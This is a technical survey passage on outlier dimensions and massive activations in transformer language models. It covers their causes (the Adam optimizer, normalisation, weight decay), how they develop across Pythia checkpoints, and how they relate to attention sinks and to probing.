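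They also looked for outliers in transformers trained on other data. A protein model and an audio model, both with vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, had none, but a vision transformer had two outlier dimensions. Zeroing both cut its accuracy on a 100-category image test from 92.5% to 84.9%, while zeroing two random coordinates lowered it by 0.1 percentage points. Image patches don't come from a vocabulary with common and rare words, so skewed word frequencies can't be the only cause.

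Macocco and colleagues found a more specific role for frequency in the last layer. If the coordinates in the outlier set $O$ hardly vary, their part of the score $w_k\cdot h$ for a candidate next token $k$,

$$b_k = \sum_{j\in O} w_{kj}\,h_j,$$

is nearly the same for every input and works as a fixed bonus for token $k$. In Pythia-12B the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", about as much as the other 5,084 coordinates together add in contexts where the model does predict it. A bonus of 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 150. The bonus stays in place when the model predicts a rarer word such as "States", and the ordinary coordinates then have to outweigh it.

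Five of the eight models follow this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions add almost nothing to the scores, and StableLM-12B follows neither pattern.

Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicts common words more often when its outliers are set to zero, while Macocco and colleagues found that most of the newer models they studied predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues point out that BERT fills in blanks while their models predict the next word, and that the two groups define outliers differently. Both results link outliers to word frequency, but they don't show that frequency creates outliers, or explain why a bias towards common words should sit in single coordinates when any direction in activation space could store it.

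Hämmerl and colleagues describe a rival explanation by Luo and colleagues (2021), who attributed outliers to the position vectors that BERT-like models add to each token's embedding. A version of RoBERTa without these vectors had no outliers, but it also predicted text much worse, so it may not have learned enough to develop any. Pythia has outliers even though it encodes position inside its attention layers and adds no position vectors to the residual stream.

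### Adam and the coordinate axes

An explanation based on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, does address the choice of axes. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, changes each weight $w_i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_i$ a running average of that weight's gradient, and $\hat v_i$ a running average of its square. Every weight gets its own divisor. On the first step, $\hat m_i/\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ is simply $+1$ or $-1$, whatever the size of the gradient.

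Adam's per-coordinate scaling breaks the symmetry between coordinates that the transformer's arithmetic otherwise has. For a gradient of $(1, 0.01)$, plain gradient descent moves the weights along that vector, but Adam's first step is proportional to $(1, 1)$, about 45 degrees away. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is about $(0.71, -0.70)$, and Adam's first step is proportional to $(1, -1)$, which points along $(1, 0)$ in the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent.

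McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, credit this account to Elhage and colleagues (2023), who ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes of activations lining up with the axes and traced the alignment to Adam's use of a separate divisor for each weight. These divisors could also help a coordinate stay large, because a weight with a tiny but steady gradient has a tiny divisor and so gets a nearly full-size update. McClendon and colleagues measured this in Pythia-410M for the weights that produce massive activations. The raw gradients were much too weak to offset weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, but they were strong enough after Adam's scaling. The same mechanism may apply to outlier dimensions, though the experiment didn't test this.

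Better evidence comes from changing the optimizer. McClendon and colleagues report that Park and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to favour no axis, trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and found none of the usual activation outliers. Their model trained on more than three times as many tokens as Pythia, so undertraining probably doesn't explain the result. However, the result comes from one fairly small model.

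Muon, a newer optimizer, makes a further test possible. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), which compares the two optimizers, describes how Muon rescales whole directions of a weight matrix. From a running sum of gradients $M$ it computes

$$O = (MM^\top)^{-1/2}M.$$

Muon turns the momentum matrix $M$ into the update $O = (MM^\top)^{-1/2}M$. If a rotation $R$ is applied to the residual stream, $M$ becomes $RM$, and the update becomes $(RMM^\top R^\top)^{-1/2}RM = RO$. The update rotates with the residual stream, so Muon doesn't favor any particular axis. If Adam's per-parameter divisors cause the outlier dimensions, models trained with Muon should have fewer of them.

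In practice the test isn't clean, because developers who train with Muon usually keep Adam for the embeddings and biases, and the embeddings feed straight into the residual stream. According to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Muon spreads the strength of a weight matrix almost evenly over its directions, while Adam leaves it uneven. But even weights don't guarantee even activations. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was pretrained with a variant of Muon, so a large model for this comparison exists.

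### Normalisation and other training conditions

Adam doesn't always produce large outliers. Qiu and colleagues used it throughout their experiments and still shrank the outliers a great deal by changing the architecture. They suggest that outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates, because under RMSNorm one huge coordinate makes all the others smaller. In a vector with 2,048 coordinates of size 1, raising a single coordinate to 78 roughly doubles the root mean square, which halves the rest after normalisation.

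The learned gains fit this explanation. In one of their models, coordinate 304 is an outlier, and its gain after RMSNorm falls as low as 0.004, while most gains are close to 1. Later layers therefore receive almost none of the coordinate's value, and it affects them mainly through RMSNorm's division.

If outliers exist to do this rescaling, a model with another way to rescale should depend on them less. In models of 2 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues first added gates to the attention layers, which removes most of the massive activations and leaves mainly the outlier dimensions. Adding a learned gate after each normalisation then cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the training loss, from 1.957 to 1.951. In a model without gates, replacing RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 73 but raised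 the loss from 1.964 to 2.216.

This seems to contradict the finding that layer normalisation is not the cause, but both results can hold if normalisation gives the model a use for one very large component and Adam's divisors put that component on an axis. The learned gains could also favour an axis, since a gain can suppress one coordinate but not a direction that spans several. However, Qiu and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2024), who found that outliers persist without the gains. So the gains aren't necessary, and Adam remains the better-supported explanation for why outliers align with axes.

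Other training settings also affect outlier dimensions. According to McClendon and colleagues, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) found that these dimensions depend on how developers train a model and are not an inherent product of its size. Stronger weight decay and gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients, both suppress them. Macocco and colleagues' counts are consistent with this finding. OPT-13B has 4 outlier dimensions in its last layer and Qwen-14B has 38, although the two models are nearly the same size. Their architectures also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training settings.

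### When outlier dimensions appear

Kovaleva and colleagues trained a medium-sized BERT from scratch and saw outliers emerge around step 50,000 of 250,000, about when the model began to predict text much better. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the warm-up, when the learning rate rises, also ended around then. They found two outlier dimensions in the public MultiBERT checkpoints. Removing coordinate 218 began to hurt the model after step 80,000, while the effect of removing coordinate 674 grew only after about a million steps, halfway through the run.

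The most detailed record is for Pythia-12B. Macocco and colleagues counted the outlier dimensions in its last layer at several checkpoints and measured its next-word accuracy with and without them.

| Step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, outliers at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy with outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
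| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 (end) | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

Most of the outlier dimensions appear between steps 2,000 and 4,000, within the first 3% of training, but the model hardly depends on them at that point. Zeroing them lowers accuracy by 0.4 points at step 4,000 and by 8.7 points at the end of training. Only 11 of the 38 outlier dimensions at step 4,000 are still outliers when training finishes.

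The table also weakens the simplest version of the frequency account. At step 500 the model overpredicts words such as "the", "and" and "of", yet it has only one outlier dimension. A preference for common words can therefore exist without outliers, and the model seems to move this preference into outlier dimensions later.

OLMo 2's first public checkpoint comes too late in training to show when its outliers formed. In a 24-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues saw the largest values rise quickly early on and then shrink slowly as the learning rate fell, so an outlier's size can keep changing long after it appears.

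### Whether outlier dimensions carry information

Removing outlier dimensions can badly damage a model. Kovaleva and colleagues set the gains and biases of BERT's two outlier dimensions to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of its roughly 110 million parameters. The loss on filling in missing words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing the same number of random parameters raised it only to 2.31. Zeroing the outliers after fine-tuning BERT on language tasks lowered scores by up to 44 points.

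Zeroing the outliers before fine-tuning lowered no score by more than 3 points. With some training, the rest of the network could supply whatever the tasks needed. This suggests the layers had come to depend on a large value being there more than on any information it carried about the text.

Zeroing a coordinate is a poor test of how much information it carries. Setting a coordinate that averages 180 to zero moves every activation by about 180. If the coordinate were constant, a probe could learn nothing about the input from it, but zeroing it could still ruin the model's predictions. The fixed bonus for common words in Pythia-12B is close to this case. Replacing each outlier with its average value would be a fairer test, since it keeps the offset and removes only the variation.

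Removing outlier dimensions does not always harm a model. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on predictions. Macocco and colleagues found that removal lowered accuracy by 17.7 points in Qwen-14B but by 0.2 points in OPT-13B.

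Rudman and colleagues tested directly whether a single outlier dimension carries task information. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks, then classified examples by comparing the value of each fine-tuned model's highest-variance coordinate with a threshold chosen on training data. In GPT-2, average accuracy was 79.7% with the single coordinate and 81.9% with the whole model. With the single coordinate, Pythia-410M matched its full-model accuracy of 91.4% on one task, but its accuracy on another fell from 71.9% to 47.7%, no better than guessing. BERT's average fell from 83.6% to 69.4%.

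So an outlier dimension can hold nearly everything that a task needs. But fine-tuning trained these networks to separate the two answers, and it may have put the answer into a coordinate that already varied a lot. GPT-2's top three outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning, but that doesn't show that they held the answer beforehand. Deleting outlier dimensions before probing a pretraining checkpoint could therefore lose information, though this result doesn't show how often that happens.

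Deleting a coordinate from a probe's input is also much milder than zeroing it in the network, because the model itself runs unchanged and the probe can lose only the variation in that coordinate. Some of that variation is better removed. In Pythia-12B, the values of many outlier dimensions correlate with how common the predicted next word is. If the texts that express a concept also happen to lead the model to predict more common words, a probe can learn word frequency instead of the concept.

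Standardising loses nothing. Any linear probe on the raw activation is also a linear probe on the standardised one, since

$$w\cdot x + b = \sum_j (w_j s_j)\,z_j + (b + w\cdot m).$$

The scores are identical, but fitting works better when no coordinate is hundreds of times larger than the rest. A researcher who suspects that the outliers carry a misleading cue can fit one probe with them and one without, then compare the probes on texts that lack the cue. Anyone who deletes the outliers should make a new list of them at every checkpoint. In Pythia-12B, using a list made at step 4,000 would mean deleting 27 coordinates that are ordinary by the end of training and missing 25 of the final 36 outliers.

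## Massive activations and how they develop during pretraining

LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta, has 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream. In the middle layers, the median coordinate has an absolute value of 0.2, and only about one in a hundred exceeds 1.1. But coordinates 1415 and 2533 reach values of up to about 2,600 at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found such values in many language models and named them massive activations.

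Values this large can dominate an average over many tokens. A massive activation that grows or shrinks during pretraining can therefore change the mean activation and the average activation length, even if the activations of all other tokens stay the same.

### Definition and thresholds

Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value $a$ in a layer's output $h$ as massive if

$$|a| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|a|}{\mathrm{median}(|h|)} \gtrsim 1000 .$$

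In LLaMA2-7B, the five largest values are 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, and the median is 0.2. The fifth exceeds the threshold of 100 but is only about 800 times the median, which is too small a ratio to count as massive, so at most four values in a text qualify.

The positions of massive activations differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at punctuation marks and at a few words with little content, such as "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that Mistral-7B has them at the first punctuation mark of a text, but that they appear at the model's start-of-text marker when it is added to the front. Anyone who leaves these tokens out before computing a mean should therefore check the positions for each model and text format.

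Massive activations and outlier dimensions often lie in different coordinates. Under a definition from earlier work, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found that none of them hold massive activations. But in Qwen3-235B-A22B, the two overlap.

The thresholds miss massive activations in small models. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found a few values in layer 3 that are far larger than all the others but still well below 100. The largest value in this model is only 83 times the median. Whether a value exceeds 100 depends on the overall scale of a model's activations, which varies between models, and the ratio of the largest value to the median grows with model size. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues therefore drop both thresholds and track this ratio in each layer.

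Among 500,000 random draws from a normal distribution, the largest absolute value is about 7 times the median, so a ratio of 83 is far larger than chance would produce.

### How a massive activation forms

The process starts at the first token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token gives itself a weight of 1 in every attention head. Its attention output is then a fixed linear function of its own normalised activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, argue that in the early layers this function turns almost every first token towards one direction $s$. They tried every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and in each model at least 98.4% of the items produced massive activations. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting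 values.

A feed-forward block in an early layer then amplifies activations that point along $s$. In Llama models, this block computes many products of two weighted sums of its normalised input $x$, so its output is roughly quadratic in $x$. (One of the two sums first passes through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged.) For the few coordinates $k$ that become massive, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a single term dominates:

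$$F(x)_k \approx c_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 = c_k\, d \cos^2\theta .$$

Here $s$ has length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$, and $c_k$ is a constant for that coordinate. The factor $d$, the number of coordinates, appears because the normalised input has length $\sqrt d$.

With $d = 4{,}096$, an input in a random direction typically has $\cos^2\theta$ of about $1/4{,}096$, so the output is about $c_k$. An input that points exactly along $s$ produces an output 4,096 times as large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

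Experiments on other models also trace massive activations to a single early layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates the jump in Qwen3-4B at layer 7. In that layer, the learned gains of the normalisation before the feed-forward block enlarge the first token more than other tokens, and the feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying.

Oh and colleagues traced the massive activations of Llama-3-8B to five rows in each of two weight matrices in the feed-forward block of layer 2. These rows make up about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 73.0% to 39.4%. Zeroing the rest of the two matrices instead left accuracy at 71.0%.

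Oh and colleagues conclude that pretraining concentrates on these weights. A simpler reading is that the five tasks need little else from this one block. The result is also weaker in a larger model, since Llama-3-70B fell from 80.1% to 59.4% with only its five rows kept.

### From a massive activation to an attention sink

Once a massive activation enters the residual stream, it stays there through most of the network. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activation by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

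In the layers between, the massive activation changes each block's input. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive activations at the first token average about −1,278 and −788, which give the token's activation vector a length of about 1,500 and a root mean square of about 21. RMSNorm divides by this root mean square, so before the learned gains the two values become about −61 and −38, while a coordinate of median size, 0.4, shrinks to 0.02. The normalised vector is therefore little more than two numbers that are almost the same in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the activation vectors of different tokens with massive activations have cosine similarities close to 1 after the early block that creates the massive activations.

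An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention although it carries little content. Massive activations make a sink easy to produce because they leave the token's normalised activation nearly constant. Keys depend only on this normalised activation, so every token with massive activations gets almost the same key. In some heads, the queries of other tokens match this key better than the keys of ordinary tokens, so the first token gets a high score in every text. Attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, the head can put its weight on the first token.

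Attention to a sink adds almost the same vector to every token that attends to it, so the head in effect adds a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B these vectors are nearly identical across receiving tokens and similar across texts.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" tested whether massive activations carry any information about the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the paper changed only these activations, at most four values per text, in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75% and raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 5.47 to infinity on one set of texts. Setting them to their average across 100 texts instead left accuracy at 68.94% and perplexity at 5.47.

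LLaMA2-7B therefore depends on the massive activations being present but loses nothing when they stop varying.

### Why the values are so large

In a model that normalises each block's input, a massive activation of 2,600 has almost the same effect in the forward pass as one of 1,300, since either one dominates the normalised vector. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes that the size matters in the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change during training.

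Attention carries gradients as well as information. In one head, the output at position $t$ is $y_t = \sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}v_j$, where $a_{tj}$ is the attention weight that $t$ gives to $j$ and $v_j$ is the value vector of $j$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_t$, then the gradient with respect to the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t .$$

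Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token, and their gradients share a common part $\mu$. That part contributes $500\mu$ to the gradient at the first token's value vector, but only $\mu$ at the value vector of an ordinary token that gets a weight of 0.001 from each of them. Chen and colleagues call this concentration of gradient on the first token a gradient sink.

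At the normalised input of each attention layer, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. This held in models of 0.1 to 1 billion parameters trained for the study and in four public models of 7 to 9 billion. The gradients for the public models were computed on the finished weights, so those figures only approximate what happened during training.

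Normalisation can damp this gradient. Because RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, a given small change to the input changes the output a tenth as much when the input is ten times as long. The gradient that passes back through the normalisation shrinks by the same factor:

$$\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal L\rVert \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y \mathcal L\rVert ,$$

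where $y$ is the normalised vector, $\gamma_i$ are the learned gains and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates of $x$. In the LLaMA2-13B example, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is about 21, so the gradient is about 21 times weaker than it would be for a first token whose root mean square was 1. On this account, a massive activation protects the rest of the network from the gradient that its own token collects.

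McClendon and colleagues tested the inverse relation between the gradient and the root mean square in a 51-million-parameter model. They removed the sink token's largest coordinate, or one of several other large ones, by zeroing the weights that write it, then measured both quantities. The product of the two stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 in every case. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%. The damping therefore depends on the total length of the sink token's activation, and the largest coordinate has no special role.

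A stronger test reduces the gradient itself and checks whether massive activations shrink. Chen and colleagues replaced each value vector $v$ by

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v ,$$

with a learned constant $C$ for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a tenth of $C$, the change multiplies most of the gradient through $v$ by 0.09, whereas a vector with $\lVert v\rVert^2 = 10C$ keeps 91% of it. In a model of 0.3 billion parameters, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to that of its neighbours fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The massive activations shrank substantially and the attention sinks remained.

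This change also shortens the value vectors in the forward pass, which alone could explain the result. So Chen and colleagues trained another model in which the forward pass used the original $v$ and only the gradient calculation used the modified version. The massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and the model kept substantial attention sinks. This is the best evidence for the gradient account, because only the gradient calculation differed from that of the ordinary model.

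The evidence comes from models of one architecture type with up to 1 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues do not rule out a role for the optimizer or the data. The inequality also gives a reason for massive activations to grow but not to stop growing, because a longer activation always satisfies it.

### Growth across the Pythia checkpoints

To see when massive activations appear, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues ran ten text sequences through the checkpoints of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each of the 188 layers, they computed the ratio of the largest absolute value in the layer's output to the median absolute value, and averaged this ratio over the texts.

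At step 0, no layer had massive activations. By the end of training, the largest ratio was 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 in the 1.4 billion model and 3,200 in the 12 billion model. The ratio climbed steeply with model size up to about 1 billion parameters, levelled off, and rose again beyond 6 billion.

The ratio follows one of two courses during training, depending on the layer's depth. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the ratio in layers 1 to 3 and the last layer, 16, peaks early and then declines towards a constant level. In layers 4 to 15, it rises ever more slowly, like a logarithm, and is still rising at the final step. The other models show a similar division, most clearly those with at least 410 million parameters. Peaks generally occur within the first 60,000 of the 143,000 steps.

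One formula fits both courses:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\ln x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0 ,$$

where $t$ is the training step. $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\gamma$ and $t_0$ stretch and shift time, $K$ is the level that the curve approaches in the long run, and $\kappa$ is the rate of decay. (Here $\gamma$ is a single number and has nothing to do with the normalisation gains.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the position of the peak:

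$$x\ln x = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

The curve peaks at $x \approx 29.5$ for $\kappa = 0.01$ and at $x \approx 190$ for $\kappa = 0.001$. For $\kappa = 0$ it is a plain logarithm and never peaks. Layers that peak early therefore have a larger $\kappa$, relative to their time scale, than layers that keep rising.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted the five parameters separately for each layer. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation across checkpoints that the curve accounts for, was 0.984. The average for a single model was lowest in the smallest model, at 0.931, and above 0.99 in four of the others.

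The fit describes the growth well but doesn't explain it. With five free parameters per layer, the curve has a lot of freedom to follow a smooth series, which has 37 points for the 1-billion-parameter model. The fit also can't show what would happen after the last checkpoint. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues expect the ratio in the middle layers to keep rising with more training, but a curve with a tiny $\kappa$, which would turn down later, looks almost the same up to step 143,000 as one with $\kappa = 0$.

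They also trained a statistical model to predict the five parameters from a network's depth, width and number of heads. It predicted the long-run level accurately, but the timing and height of the growth only moderately well. This shows that architecture influences the curve within Pythia. It can't show that architecture alone determines the curve, because the Pythia models all learned from the same text with similar training settings.

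### When the ratio rises and the massive activation shrinks

The ratio of a massive activation to the median depends on how both change during training. It rises whenever the median falls by a larger proportion than the massive activation does. For example, if the massive activation falls from 50 to 40 while the median falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 250 to 400.

McClendon and colleagues observed this in their own 8-layer model, which has 51 million parameters and 512 coordinates and which they trained for 40,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. In layer 5, the ratio rose throughout training to about 400 and fitted the Pythia formula with an $R^2$ of 0.999. The massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. At the sink token, all 98 large coordinates in layer 2 and 382 of 398 in layer 5 also rose and then fell.

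The rising curves in Pythia's middle layers therefore don't show that the massive activations themselves grow until the end of training. McClendon and colleagues measured their absolute sizes in Pythia-410M from step 16,000 to the end of training. The three largest coordinates at the sink token grew for a while and then declined mildly. Those ranked fourth to twelfth at step 16,000 shrank much more, and at different times.

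As a result, the sink token's activation became concentrated in a few coordinates. The three largest held 55% of its squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. McClendon and colleagues also ranked the coordinates by size and measured the largest ratio between one coordinate and the next. This ratio grew from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end, although the ratio of largest to median had mostly settled by step 10,000. A plot of the Pythia ratio would not show this late change.

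Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues take the median over all tokens in the layer's output, while McClendon and colleagues take it over the coordinates of the sink token, so their ratios are not directly comparable.

### Which coordinates become massive

Two models with the same architecture and data can have massive activations in different coordinates. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed. The three coordinates with the largest activations at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The number of dominant coordinates, the layer where they first appeared and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds.

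Within a single run, the largest coordinates settle early. In the standard Pythia-410M, the three largest coordinates at the end of training were already the top three at about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate was first 221, then 308, and then 207 from about step 5,000 onward. The same three coordinates were the largest in ten unrelated texts.

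The outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B were much less stable over the same period. The two results come from models of different sizes, and for one of them the comparison covers only the top three coordinates. Still, a researcher masking massive activations across a checkpoint series can probably make one list after the first few thousand steps and check it against the last checkpoint.

It is unknown why some large coordinates survive and others collapse. McClendon and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M, Adam's scaled updates opposed weight decay about equally strongly in the coordinates that survived and in those that were large at step 16,000 but later collapsed. In smaller Pythia models, the number of surviving coordinates was also unrelated to the total attention that the sink received.

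McClendon and colleagues argue that suppressing particular coordinates may be pointless because the sink will re-form on others, and they cite the seed experiments as confirmation. Those experiments show that the coordinates differ between runs, but they don't show that a run in progress would switch coordinates. When they removed the massive activation from their 51-million-parameter model and continued training for a few hundred steps, it re-formed in the same coordinate.

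The attention sink doesn't depend on any single coordinate. In Pythia-410M at step 16,000, zeroing any one of the top three coordinates throughout the network lowered the average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015. Zeroing all three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

### Weight decay and the peak

In AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, weight decay enters each training step through the term $\lambda w$:

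$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam's scaling and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay coefficient. McClendon and colleagues tested whether weight decay causes the decline in activation size after the peak.

They took a checkpoint of their 51-million-parameter model from near the peak and continued training for 8,000 steps, once with weight decay and once without. Both continuations used the same batches in the same order, a constant learning rate and the optimizer state saved with the checkpoint. The median absolute value of the coordinates kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it. When weight decay was combined with the normal decreasing learning rate schedule, the median fell by 18%.

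Weight decay causes the median to start falling, and the learning-rate schedule makes it fall faster. This result does not apply to the massive activation itself, which was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate. McClendon and colleagues measure at the sink token unless they say otherwise, so the findings may not hold for the activations of ordinary tokens.

They then repeated the experiment on the normal schedule with $\lambda$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and recorded when the massive activation peaked. Each doubling of $\lambda$ made the peak come earlier by roughly the same amount. The peak size was proportional to about $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halved it. With $\lambda = 0$, there was no peak within the observed steps.

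The exponent has a simple explanation. Let $w$ be the weights that write the coordinate into the residual stream, and suppose that the size of the massive activation is proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$. At each step the gradient pushes $\lVert w\rVert$ up by some amount $p$ and weight decay pulls it down by $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$, so

$$\frac{d\lVert w\rVert}{dt} \propto p - \lambda\lVert w\rVert .$$

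Growth stops when $p = \lambda\lVert w\rVert$. If $p$ were constant, the peak would be proportional to $1/\lambda$. If $p$ instead falls as the weights grow, with $p = c/\lVert w\rVert$ for some constant $c$, growth stops at $\lVert w\rVert^2 = c/\lambda$. The peak is then proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, which matches the observed exponent.

The same assumption implies that $\lVert w\rVert$ should grow as $\sqrt t$ before the peak, while weight decay is still negligible. McClendon and colleagues found this growth when they measured the weights. This agreement makes the explanation more credible, which helps because a sweep over four values of $\lambda$ in one small model is weak evidence for a power law.

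The balance doesn't explain the decline after the peak. In the run with $\lambda = 0.1$, $\lVert w\rVert$ kept rising from 10.8 to 11.5 while the massive activation shrank. The size of the massive activation per unit of $\lVert w\rVert$ fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

Some other process also limits the activation's size. After the weights that write the largest coordinate were doubled, 300 more steps of training removed 73% of the resulting excess in the sink token's root mean square. When the 16 largest coordinates were scaled up to create the same excess, training removed 71%. Training seems to reduce excess total length, regardless of which coordinates it comes from.

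Weight decay also led to smaller massive activations in much larger models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the largest activation value at the end was 3,818. Without weight decay, it was 12,275, and perplexity was slightly worse (10.4 rather than 10.1). A model trained on 200 billion tokens ended with a largest value of 1,848. This is consistent with a decline late in training, but it compares the ends of two runs rather than checkpoints from one.

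### Training recipes without massive activations

Removing a finished model's massive activations can make it collapse, but this doesn't mean that a model needs them to learn. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed one part of the training recipe at a time in their 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows some of their results. The sink ratio is roughly the share of attention heads that give a large part of their attention to the first token.

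| Recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: RMSNorm on each block's input | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| RMSNorm on each block's output as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but the attention input norm covers only queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A function of each coordinate separately in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
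| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Three changes to normalisation cut the largest activation by 86% to 98% without removing the attention sinks. Normalising each block's output limits how much a single block can add to the residual stream, which makes a massive activation harder to produce. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately removes the shared division, so a massive activation no longer shrinks the other coordinates in the forward pass or their gradients in the backward pass. Both the forward and the gradient accounts predict that massive activations would be of little use in such a model.

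Gated attention removes attention sinks along with the massive activations. A gate multiplies each head's output by a factor that the model computes from the current activation, so it can switch a head off without the head having to attend to the first token. When the gates were the same for every input, they couldn't switch a head off in one context and on in another, and the model kept most of its sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models learn sinks as a substitute for gating when the architecture doesn't provide it.

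Sun, Chen and colleagues found another substitute for massive activations in small GPT-2 models. They gave each attention head an extra key and value vector that the model learns as parameters and that belong to no token. This model had no massive activations and predicted text as well as the standard one. A model that had an extra token at the start of every text instead of these vectors still developed massive activations. The gradient account may explain why. The extra token's activation in the residual stream collects gradients through attention and passes through normalisation like any other, whereas the extra key and value vectors have no such activation.

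Massive activations are a result of the training recipe, and models can reach about the same perplexity without them. They should cause much less trouble when comparing checkpoints from a gated model, or one with output normalisation, than when comparing checkpoints from Pythia or LLaMA2. Even in an ordinary finished model, moderate changes are harmless or slightly useful. When Shi and colleagues hid some of the coordinates with the largest normalisation gains from the attention layers of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, its sinks weakened and its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 53.8% to 54.3%.

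The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the gradient account, under which fewer sinks should mean a smaller gradient at the first token and a smaller massive activation. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the loss only at positions from 1,024 onwards, the sink ratio fell to 13.0%, but the largest value rose tenfold to 38,470.

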